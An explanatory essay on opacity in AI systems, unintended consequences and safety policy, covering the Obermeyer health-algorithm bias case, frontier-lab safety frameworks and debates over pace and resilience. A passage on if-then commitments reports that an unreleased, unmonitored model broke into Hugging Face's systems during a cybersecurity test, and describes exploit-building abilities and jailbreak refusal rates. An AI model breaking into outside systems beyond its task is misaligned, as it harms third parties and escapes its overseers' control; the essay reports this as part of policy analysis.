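# Anticipating and safeguarding against unintended consequences of opaque AI systems while development continues

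## Opaque AI systems and unintended consequences: the basic ideas

An AI system is opaque if people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, or cannot explain this well enough for the purpose at hand. Many AI systems in ordinary use fit that description. They rank patients for extra care, filter email, translate documents and write software, often well, but the companies that built them cannot fully explain how. The same kind of program can be clear enough for one purpose and too opaque for another. Few people need to know why a filter put a message in the spam folder, but a judge who relies on a risk score to set bail needs to know much more about how the program produced it.

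Opacity matters mostly because unintended consequences are harder to predict and easier to miss when nobody can say how a system reaches its answers. An unintended consequence is an effect of building or using a system that its makers and users were not trying to produce, whether or not anyone foresaw it. Safeguards are technical, organisational or legal measures meant to prevent, detect or limit harm. Experts disagree about how societies should study unintended consequences while development continues, which safeguards they should adopt, and how far caution should slow the work down.

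### How developers train a neural network

Most of the systems at issue are neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it; the philosopher Stefan Buijsman describes machine-learning systems in general this way, as mathematical functions that people arrive at by optimisation. The smallest part of a network, a unit, does simple arithmetic. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and in one common design passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not:

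output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Units are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs. The whole network is a function f(x; θ) that turns an input x, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an answer, where θ stands for all the weights and constants.

At the start the weights are random and the answers are worthless. Developers feed in examples whose right answers they know, and measure how far off the network is with a single number, the loss L(θ). A procedure called backpropagation then works out, for every weight, which way a small change would lower the loss. The training program moves all the weights a small step η in that direction,

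θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

and repeats this with fresh examples a great many times. For a language model the examples are stretches of text, and the right answer is the next word or piece of a word. Makers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) follow this with post-training, which refines the model for particular tasks. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, improvements in ability increasingly come from this later stage.

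People choose much of this process, including the data, the size of the network and what counts as a mistake, but they do not choose the weights. An engineer can open the file and read any weight, but GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion of them, and reading one per second would take about 5,500 years. The bigger problem is that no weight has a label. Each contributes to a huge number of different answers, and its contribution to any one of them depends on the other weights. The engineer can also replay every multiplication behind a single answer, but even this exact and complete replay does not contain a reason that a person could check or dispute, such as "the applicant's income was too low". Interpretability research aims to supply such reasons by explaining a model's behaviour from its internal workings.

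### Where opacity comes from

Unreadable weights are only one cause of opacity. The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), separated three.

The simplest of Burrell's three causes of opacity is secrecy. A company or government withholds information that would help outsiders understand its system, perhaps to protect a product from rivals or to stop people from gaming it. The second cause is lack of technical skill, because reading and writing code is a specialist skill that most of the people affected by a system don't have. The third is a mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning, which involves very many variables at once, and the way people reason. Burrell illustrated this mismatch with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. A person might describe a digit by its parts, such as a closed oval or a horizontal bar, but the network's inner layer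 did not divide the task this way.

Disclosure solves the problem of secrecy, whether a company publishes its code, data and training objective or opens them to an auditor under a duty of confidence. People without technical skill also need training, or an expert they trust to read the material for them. Disclosure does not fix the mismatch, because the developers already have everything there is to disclose and still cannot explain the answers. A transparency law could therefore achieve full disclosure and leave a neural network as hard to explain as before. Since one system can have all three problems, it helps to ask in each case which of them is causing the harm.

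### Why actions have effects that nobody wanted

The study of unintended consequences predates AI and is usually traced to a 1936 article by the American sociologist Robert Merton, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. Merton's word, "unanticipated", is slightly narrower than "unintended". If a company releases translation software that it expects to put some translators out of work, though that is not its aim, the job losses are unintended but anticipated.

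Merton listed five causes of unintended consequences. The first is ignorance, including cases where people could learn more but lack the time or money. The second is error, typically the assumption that what worked before will work again in new conditions. The third is what he called the "imperious immediacy of interest", when people want the intended result so badly that they refuse to consider other results. The fourth is basic values, which can have the same effect when people feel bound to act in a certain way whatever follows. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic, in which hard work and thrift produced wealth that then eroded the austere way of life behind it. The fifth is the self-defeating prediction, where a forecast changes the behaviour it describes. Merton suggested that Marx's prediction of growing misery among workers helped to spur the labour organisations that slowed that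 process.

Opacity contributes directly to ignorance and error, but it has little to do with haste or values. A company in a hurry, for example, can overlook the side effects of a system it fully understands.

### Machines that outpace their critics

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) applied this kind of worry to learning machines when hardly any existed. His main example was a checkers program that adjusted the weight it gave to different features of a position based on its wins and losses. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener used it to argue against the view that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it.

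Wiener allowed that people might in principle understand any machine's behaviour "sooner or later", but his point was that this could be too late. If a machine acts faster than its operators can work out what it is doing, their criticism may arrive long after it could make any difference. An off switch is not enough, because the operators also need to know when to use it. Wiener compared them to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he gets no signals about where his limbs are. He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener concluded that when people cannot interrupt a machine in time, they need to be certain beforehand that the goal they have given it is what they actually want, and not just a "colorful imitation"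 of it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Wiener was mostly concerned with a machine in operation. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, found a similar problem of timing in the life of a whole technology. *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) starts from two conditions for avoiding a technology's harmful effects, which Croy sets out in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996): people must know about the harm, and they must be able to change the technology. The two conditions rarely hold at the same time. The line commentators repeat most often, for instance in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), begins "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" and goes on to say that by the time the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow.

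Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Decades later everyone could see the effects, but whole economies had grown up around the car. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that knowledge comes late because an early technology is still changing, and its effects show only once people have turned it into products, spread it widely and built it into social and economic life. This spread also weakens control, because other technologies come to depend on the original one and nobody can change it without changing them too.

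His remedy was to give up on forecasting and prefer decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and cheaply and undo at little expense. He also recommended keeping several technical options open, making performance less sensitive to error, reducing the dogmatism of experts, and favouring many small units over a few very large ones that need specialised and costly infrastructure. Genus and Stirling argue in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but neglect the rest of his advice.

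Croy raises a good objection to this argument. Correctability costs money, and how much a developer should spend on it depends on how likely and how serious the mistakes are, which Collingridge held to be unknowable at the start. If ignorance were total, Croy argues, there would be no reason to prefer the correctable path to any other. In practice it seldom is. People in 1990 could foresee the effects of the electric car far better than people in 1908 could foresee those of the petrol car. Croy concludes that prediction comes in degrees and that developers should keep at least some correctable options among those they pursue. AI systems vary widely in how correctable they are. A company can alter a model on its own servers in a day, but it cannot recall copies of weights it has already published.

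### Two versions of the precautionary principle

If knowledge of harm tends to come late, somebody has to decide what to do without it. The best-known rule for such decisions is the precautionary principle, which has a weak and a strong form.

The weak form of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 United Nations conference on environment and development. They agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The principle does not ban anything, and it covers only serious threats and measures that are worth their cost.

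The strong form of the precautionary principle dates from January 1998, when scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Racine, Wisconsin. *The Precautionary Principle* (1998), a summary by the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), lists what they added. SEHN's *Wingspread Statement* applies to any threat of harm to health or the environment, serious or not. It places the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity, not on the public. It also requires an open and democratic process that includes the people who may be affected and examines the full range of alternatives, "including no action".

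Both rules apply to AI fairly easily, although neither group was writing about it. Suppose a developer is about to release a new model, and early tests suggest, but don't prove, that it could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. Under the Rio rule, the developer could not use the inconclusive evidence as a reason to do nothing. It would have to take cost-effective measures, such as further testing before release, limits on access, or monitoring afterwards, and could then release the model. Under the Wingspread rule, it would first have to show that the release is safe, consult the people at risk, and seriously consider not releasing the model or not building it.

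Under the Rio rule, an unexplained model is one more uncertainty that does not excuse a developer from taking precautions. Opacity could be decisive under the Wingspread rule, because a developer who cannot explain a model may be unable to prove that it is safe. The Wingspread text leaves open how much proof would be enough, and critics object that a demanding standard would block useful technologies along with harmful ones.

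### A health algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

A case from American medicine shows how an unintended effect can go unnoticed in a widely used system. Many US health systems run "care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. Places are scarce, so the health systems buy software that scores patients by risk. By industry estimates, such tools cover roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically marked patients for enrolment if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

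The test was one of calibration. If R is the risk score and Y is the outcome that matters, a score treats the two groups alike when

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White],

that is, when Black and White patients with the same score have the same outcome on average. With health as the outcome, the algorithm failed badly. At the 97th percentile Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. When the researchers simulated a fair ranking, replacing healthier White patients above the line with sicker Black patients below it, the Black share of those automatically marked for the programme rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

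The cause was the manufacturer's choice of what to predict. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, and those costs served as a proxy for need. This is reasonable for most purposes, since sicker people generally cost more and the programmes aim partly to save money. But Black patients generated on average $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably in part because of barriers to care and distrust of doctors. An accurate prediction of cost would therefore understate how ill Black patients were.

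Nothing suggests that anyone wanted this result. Error fits best among Merton's causes, since a measure that works well on average failed for one group. Ignorance fits poorly, because researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spends less on Black patients with the same needs.

Secrecy helped to hide the effect. Such algorithms are usually proprietary, and independent researchers without the training data and the objective can document a disparity but only guess at its cause. The industry's own measure of performance also hid the effect. The Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. By that measure the algorithm looked fair, with Black patients at the median score costing $5,147 and White patients $4,995. A regulator who had demanded proof of fairness in advance, in the spirit of Wingspread,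 might well have been satisfied with those figures.

Obermeyer and colleagues got around the manufacturer's secrecy by using data from a hospital that was its customer. The hospital held the scores, the claims and the medical records, and the team had no contact with the manufacturer until it had finished its analysis. Comparing scores with patients' actual health was enough to reveal the disparity, but to explain it the researchers also had to know what the algorithm was predicting. They then trained three predictors that were identical except for the target. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Doctors had the final say on many enrolments but corrected little of the disparity. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent in a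 simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3.7 million patients, and got the same result: Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When it and the researchers tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. In Collingridge's terms, the mistake was easy to correct once found, but finding it took a long time. Finding the fault and designing the repair didn't require understanding the algorithm's internal calculations, so the case is strong evidence for giving outsiders access to data and objectives. It is much weaker evidence about Burrell's mismatch, which would remain even if a company disclosed everything.

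### Where experts part ways

Three broad positions dominate the debate over what to do about such systems. Some experts want development to continue, with systematic study of its effects and safeguards that tighten as evidence of danger grows. Others trust ordinary regulation and resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb, limit and recover from harms that nobody prevented. They see little to gain from holding the technology back. A third group wants to slow or stop development of the most capable systems until people know how to make them safe.

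They disagree on four questions. Must people understand how an AI system works before they rely on it, or is a good record of performance enough? Can researchers, companies and regulators find harmful effects in time to act on them? Which safeguards reduce harm, and which of those should the law require? Would slower development make AI safer, or would it mainly delay the benefits and let less careful developers take the lead?

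## The view that development should continue alongside study and safeguards

The leading developers of frontier models say that development should continue while people study its effects and add protection as the models become more capable. Anthropic writes in the summary of its safety policy that AI could speed up scientific discovery and improve health care and education, and that its risks call for "careful study and effective safeguards". In OpenAI's November 2026 essay *People must remain in control of the future*, company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. They also want limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Both companies would lose a great deal of money if the world decided to stop development, but someone with no stake in either could accept the argument.

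### The case for going on

Halting a useful technology harms people too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 100 experts, concentrates on dangers but also describes useful applications in health care, education and research. It estimates that at least 700 million people use the leading systems each week. If AI helps researchers find a treatment two years sooner, a two-year halt harms the patients who would have had it. This argument is stronger for keeping existing systems in use than for building more capable ones, whose benefits are still forecasts. But the benefits of today's systems were also only forecasts when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and a halt then would have prevented most of them.

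Many of the effects, good and bad, also show up only in use. One general-purpose model can end up in schools, law offices and hospitals, and its developer cannot test it in advance for everything people will do with it. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be after release. Some of the effects they discuss, such as falling demand for early-career writers, could hardly appear in a laboratory. To study a hospital algorithm, Obermeyer and colleagues likewise needed the records of patients it had already scored. Defenders of continued development conclude that halting releases would cut off much of the evidence about what the systems do.

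The evaluation gap also weakens their case. If tests before release predict risk poorly, a good result on them is a weak reason to release a model. The usual answer is to release the model in stages, starting with a few users, and to keep the ability to withdraw it. This is reasonable for a model on a company's own servers, but it fails for open-weight models, whose weights are already public. Bengio and colleagues note that even when a company can still change a model, repairs after release disrupt the work of everyone who depends on it.

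On this view, people can manage opacity without first removing it. Testers cannot work out a model's reasons from its billions of weights, but they can give it thousands of tasks, watch what it does and restrict what it can access. They only have to show that a particular harm is unlikely in a particular setting, which is a smaller job than explaining the model in general and can start before interpretability research succeeds.

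If evidence about behaviour is good enough to rely on, it can also determine how much restraint a model needs. A program that translates menus needs less than one that can break into a power company's network, but a general halt would treat them alike. Defenders of continued development therefore want light rules for models that show no dangerous ability, strict rules for models that do, and a pause if the strict rules aren't ready. Whether this works depends on getting the evidence in time.

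### The evidence dilemma

The abilities of AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that are useless or harmful, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. Collingridge saw much the same problem with the motor car, but evidence about cars had decades to accumulate before anyone replaced the technology with something different in kind.

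Anthropic faced the dilemma when it tested whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic (2026) explains in its announcement of a new safety policy that the models now passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. These tests were also too weak to show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

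Some simple arithmetic shows what the choice between acting and waiting depends on. Suppose a safeguard costs C and completely prevents a harm of size H, but is needed only if a suspected danger is real, which has probability p. If the danger is real, let q be the chance that the harm happens before a study can confirm the danger. Acting at once costs C. Waiting costs, on average,

p[qH + (1 − q)C],

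because a real danger either does its damage first or gives people time to buy the safeguard, and an unreal one costs nothing. With C = 1, H = 100 and p = 0.1, waiting costs 0.1 + 9.9q. It is the better choice only if q is below about 9 per cent. For mistakes that people can undo cheaply, H is small and waiting usually wins. For a harm that nobody can reverse, H is so large that even a small q favours acting. The difficulty with a new and opaque model is that nobody knows p or q with any confidence, and people who disagree about pace are often disagreeing about those two numbers.

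Governments can lower q by making evidence available sooner. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but they report that China, the European Union and the United States have all begun to use such measures, including safety evaluations, disclosure, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

### How much evidence policy should wait for

In a 2025 article in *Science*, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that scientific understanding should inform policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. Governments could, for example, encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, track harms after release, and give legal protection to outside researchers who probe systems in good faith. The aim is to base regulation on what AI systems do rather than on hype.

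In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell accept that evidence is indispensable but warn against holding every regulation to a high standard of proof. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more research to delay regulations that would have cost them money. Casper and his colleagues add that the available evidence about AI is skewed, because companies choose what to disclose, harms that are easy to measure get more study than diffuse ones, and unprecedented harms have no record to study. A regulator who acts only on documented harm will therefore systematically neglect some risks, even if everyone is honest.

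The two groups agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and Casper both belonged to the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and both groups want governments to make companies produce evidence. Casper and his co-authors call this the first job of regulation and list 15 goals for it. Bommasani and colleagues worry more about policy made before the issues are well enough understood, while Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell worry more about a standard of proof that rewards companies for not looking for evidence.

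Casper and his co-authors seem right on that last point. The maker of the hospital algorithm could have compared its scores with patients' health at any time, but outsiders did it first. If regulators had to wait for proof of harm, the maker would have had a reason not to check. A duty to disclose or measure avoids this problem because its burden is small enough to justify before anyone has proved harm. Such a duty doesn't settle what to do about a model that may already have a dangerous ability. Companies have developed a different tool for that case.

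### An if-then commitment at work

In an if-then commitment, a company names a dangerous ability, tests its models for it, and promises specific protections, or a pause, if a model has it. The company can make this commitment and prepare the safeguards before anyone has proved that the danger is real. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that in 2025 published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists eight companies whose policies state conditions for halting development.

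OpenAI first applied the strictest level of its *Preparedness Framework* in the summer of 2026, to a model called Astra. It was using the April 2025 version of the framework.

The framework first names the abilities that could lead to severe harm, including cybersecurity, and sets two thresholds for them, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model also meets it if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

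OpenAI then tested whether Astra met this description. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a standard set of tasks in which a model has to build attacks from known flaws. Since it might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI made a new set from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. Astra did much better on these than the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that ran commands on the user's computer once the browser opened a single file, and it found a way for an ordinary user to gain full control of the operating system.

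The commitment took effect before these tests were complete. OpenAI announced on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical ability, and it confirmed on September 1 that Astra had reached the threshold. Acting on a risk before confirming it is close to the Rio version of the precautionary principle, and it partly answers the worry that companies will wait for proof.

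At the High level, the framework forbids release until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, it also requires such safeguards during development, even if no release is planned. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after an earlier security incident, and it held back its largest training run until August 28. It limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and trained the model to refuse more requests. On tests that try to trick a model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra does not refuse every such request, the company also relies on separate programs that watch for abuse. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's new monitoring during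 research adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

The decision belongs to OpenAI. Its internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, its leadership approves or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient. Its *Safety overview* (2026) records that it released the model on September 3, 27 days after the first announcement.

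So the commitment changed what OpenAI did, at real expense. It is much harder for outsiders to tell whether the safeguards were enough, because OpenAI defined the threshold, ran or arranged the tests, and judged the result. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to check such judgements before a release anywhere in the industry, and only limited evidence on how well the industry's risk management works in practice.

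The earlier security incident also points to a gap in if-then commitments, which protect people only if the company suspects which model might have a dangerous ability early enough to test for it. During a cybersecurity test, an unreleased OpenAI model, separate from Astra, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have stopped the break-in, but those safeguards did not apply to the model while it was still in the laboratory.

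### Companies that rewrite their own thresholds

The main objection to this approach is that a company can change the threshold when a model gets close to it. Companies revised their frameworks repeatedly in 2025 and 2026, and some of the changes loosened them.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision of the framework drew criticism. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would no longer treat large-scale persuasion as a risk under the framework, and would instead handle it through its terms of service and by monitoring use. OpenAI would also consider releasing a high-risk model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk. This second change is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. OpenAI now rates the model's ability first and then judges whether the safeguards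 are adequate.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it revised the framework to focus more sharply on the most important risks, strengthen the requirements for safeguards, and give clearer guidance on how to apply them. A clause that is harder to defend lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival has already released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The company promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to admit the adjustment publicly, and to check that it would not meaningfully add to the overall danger. Even so, the clause makes the strictness of OpenAI's rules depend partly on how its least careful competitor behaves.

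The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that this focus was too narrow. A danger counts only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and if its harm is either instantaneous or irremediable. This is a serious objection when the concern is unintended consequences, because the criteria exclude slow and diffuse effects by definition and would also have excluded the algorithm that ranked Black patients too low.

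*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another critical commentary, finds the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and the required level of assurance very unclear. It expresses only mild concern about misuse of models that stay on a company's servers, arguing that small abuses will probably come to light before large ones and that the company can then withdraw the model. This argument supports continuing development with safeguards.

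Anthropic revised its policy more extensively in February 2026. Its earlier policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. When a model passed a stated level of ability, Anthropic had to adopt the next, stricter set of safeguards. Version 3.0 separates the measures that the company will take regardless of what others do from a more ambitious set that it recommends for the whole industry. It also adds regular risk reports, with outside review in certain circumstances, and a public roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". When it announced the change, Anthropic said that its current models did not yet require outside review.

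Anthropic was unusually open about its reasons for changing the policy. The old policy had partly worked. It led Anthropic to build better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, which it put into use in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original policy in 2023. But the thresholds were much more ambiguous than Anthropic had expected. When it was unsure, it added safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty weakened its case for asking governments and rivals to do the same. Governments also moved slowly. The highest levels required protection that no company could provide alone, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which a report by the research organisation RAND described as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined those levels so that they were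 easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, is mixed. GovAI values the roadmap and the risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on what the company reports about itself. It is concerned that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it prefers honesty about limits to promises that a company won't keep. That seems fair to Anthropic, but it is less reassuring about if-then commitments, since Anthropic had not yet reached the levels at which holding back would have required the most sacrifice when it removed its promise to do so. Anthropic kept revising the policy, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, less than five months after version 3.0.

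Some revisions strengthen safety frameworks. Google DeepMind (2025), in an announcement extended in April 2026, added "tracked capability levels" to its framework. These levels prompt an assessment, and protection in proportion to the danger, before a model reaches the framework's existing critical levels. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, reports that the laboratory also raised its security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced groups outside governments.

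OpenAI also tightened its practice after the Hugging Face break-in. In August 2026 it announced that it would develop its framework to cover training and release together, because the dangers of building and testing models internally were growing. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful results. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this. A dispute also arose that summer over who was doing the work. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI replied that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), and outsiders had little means of checking who was right.

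Defenders of the frameworks can fairly say that a rule from 2023, when Anthropic's models did little more than chat, should not bind a company whose models now write and run code. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can correct. But a commitment is supposed to hold even when keeping it puts the company at a disadvantage, and if the company can amend the commitment itself, competition will always give it a reason to do so. The defenders' best response is to have someone outside the company set the threshold, or at least control changes to it. Some people inside the companies have reached a similar view about the pace of development. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that by the end of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition urging Washington to back an international framework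 that could slow development, which no company can do alone without losing ground to competitors.

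## The view that resilience and ordinary regulation matter more than restraint

Company thresholds and a negotiated slowdown both act on the developer, before most people have used the model. Some experts expect capable models to spread regardless of what the leading companies promise, so they would put most of the effort into strengthening the hospitals, power companies, courts and agencies that have to cope with the results. The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

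They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and they expect AI to have profound effects too. They see AI as a tool that people can and should control, rather than as something like a separate species, which may become superintelligent and determine its own future. Controlling it, they think, requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They offer the essay as a worldview and a median forecast, without probabilities.

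### Methods, applications and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three kinds of progress that happen at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into applications that people and businesses can use. Adoption is the decision to use them, and diffusion is the slow change in habits, workplaces and laws that follows.

Suppose a new method for reading X-rays takes one year to develop, and a product that works with hospital records takes two more. Hospitals then need ten years to run trials, retrain staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes. If researchers eliminated the first year, patients would benefit after twelve years instead of thirteen. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic and social effects of AI to take decades, even if the models improve quickly.

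The follow-up essay *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) warns against confusing access with use. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used one on any given day. About 12 per cent of American doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023. These figures are old for such a fast-moving field. The guide also notes that ChatGPT took a year to grow from 100 to 200 million users, but by early 2026 Bengio and colleagues put weekly use of the leading systems at 700 million people or more. Adoption can evidently speed up, although many of those users may not have changed how they work.

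The safety argument rests on the same chain of steps. According to the guide, benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, so society has many points at which to intervene and can worry less about the speed of development. Many limits on an AI system's power also lie outside the system, where it cannot remove them by improving its own design. This idea is attractive for opaque systems because, for example, a bank can cap a program's payments without knowing how the program chooses them.

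The claim about deployment is too strong, however, because the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was an unreleased model in a test. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a model with a task and a network connection is already in use, but then laboratories also need outside limits, and the speed and secrecy of their work matter after all. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique, also objects that even if AI's first effects arrive gradually, AI may not go on behaving like earlier technologies. That is correct, so the case for slow change has to rest on the causes of delay, not on the early usage figures.

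### Why they prefer resilience to restriction

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, accept that slow adoption offers no protection against criminals, who can do harm without waiting for any organisation to change its habits. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI develops dangerous abilities its makers do not foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary regulation.

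Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts activity because of anticipated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making law. The more of these features a policy has, the stronger its justification needs to be. A licensing system that let officials block the release of any model could have all three. Testing before release is relatively mild if the government does it well, and they think it could help by giving defenders time to prepare.

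Kapoor and Narayanan argue mainly against nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous abilities in few hands. Nuclear nonproliferation has needed inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was enforceable only because a bomb requires enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck. The basic techniques are public, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that widely available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to models on company servers, and perhaps research itself. They compare such restrictions to the American campaign against encryption in the 1990s. The government imposed export controls and criminally investigated a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption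 became the basis of online banking.

Resilience would spread defences across society. After the first internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage, companies paid outsiders to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and repaired software faster. Governments did not ration computers. Defenders also benefited from free programs that search for flaws on a scale no person could match. For biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan propose measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which help whether or not the attacker used AI.

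The software precedent is weaker than it was when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in May 2026. Older tools mostly found flaws and left people to exploit them. By September, OpenAI had confirmed that Astra could find unknown flaws in well-defended systems and build attacks that exploit them. If copies of such abilities spread within months, defenders have only months to prepare. Schools and hospitals are slow to adopt useful products for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and they are likely to be just as slow to adopt protection. Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of this, saying that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and that the US federal government is not known for its competence at such work.

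### What the 2026 restatement grants

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research organisation, STABL. They rate people on two scales and want to score high on both: how seriously they take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the obstacles between a new ability and its effects. Many heads of AI companies score high on the first and low on the second, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing capability progress as the main way to stay safe. Others score the opposite way and want to protect existing professions and institutions from the technology.

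In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. People who want to preserve current arrangements tend to stop there, while Kapoor and colleagues want to ask whether trials could be faster without becoming less safe. They therefore see institutions as a source of stability, but also as needing serious reform.

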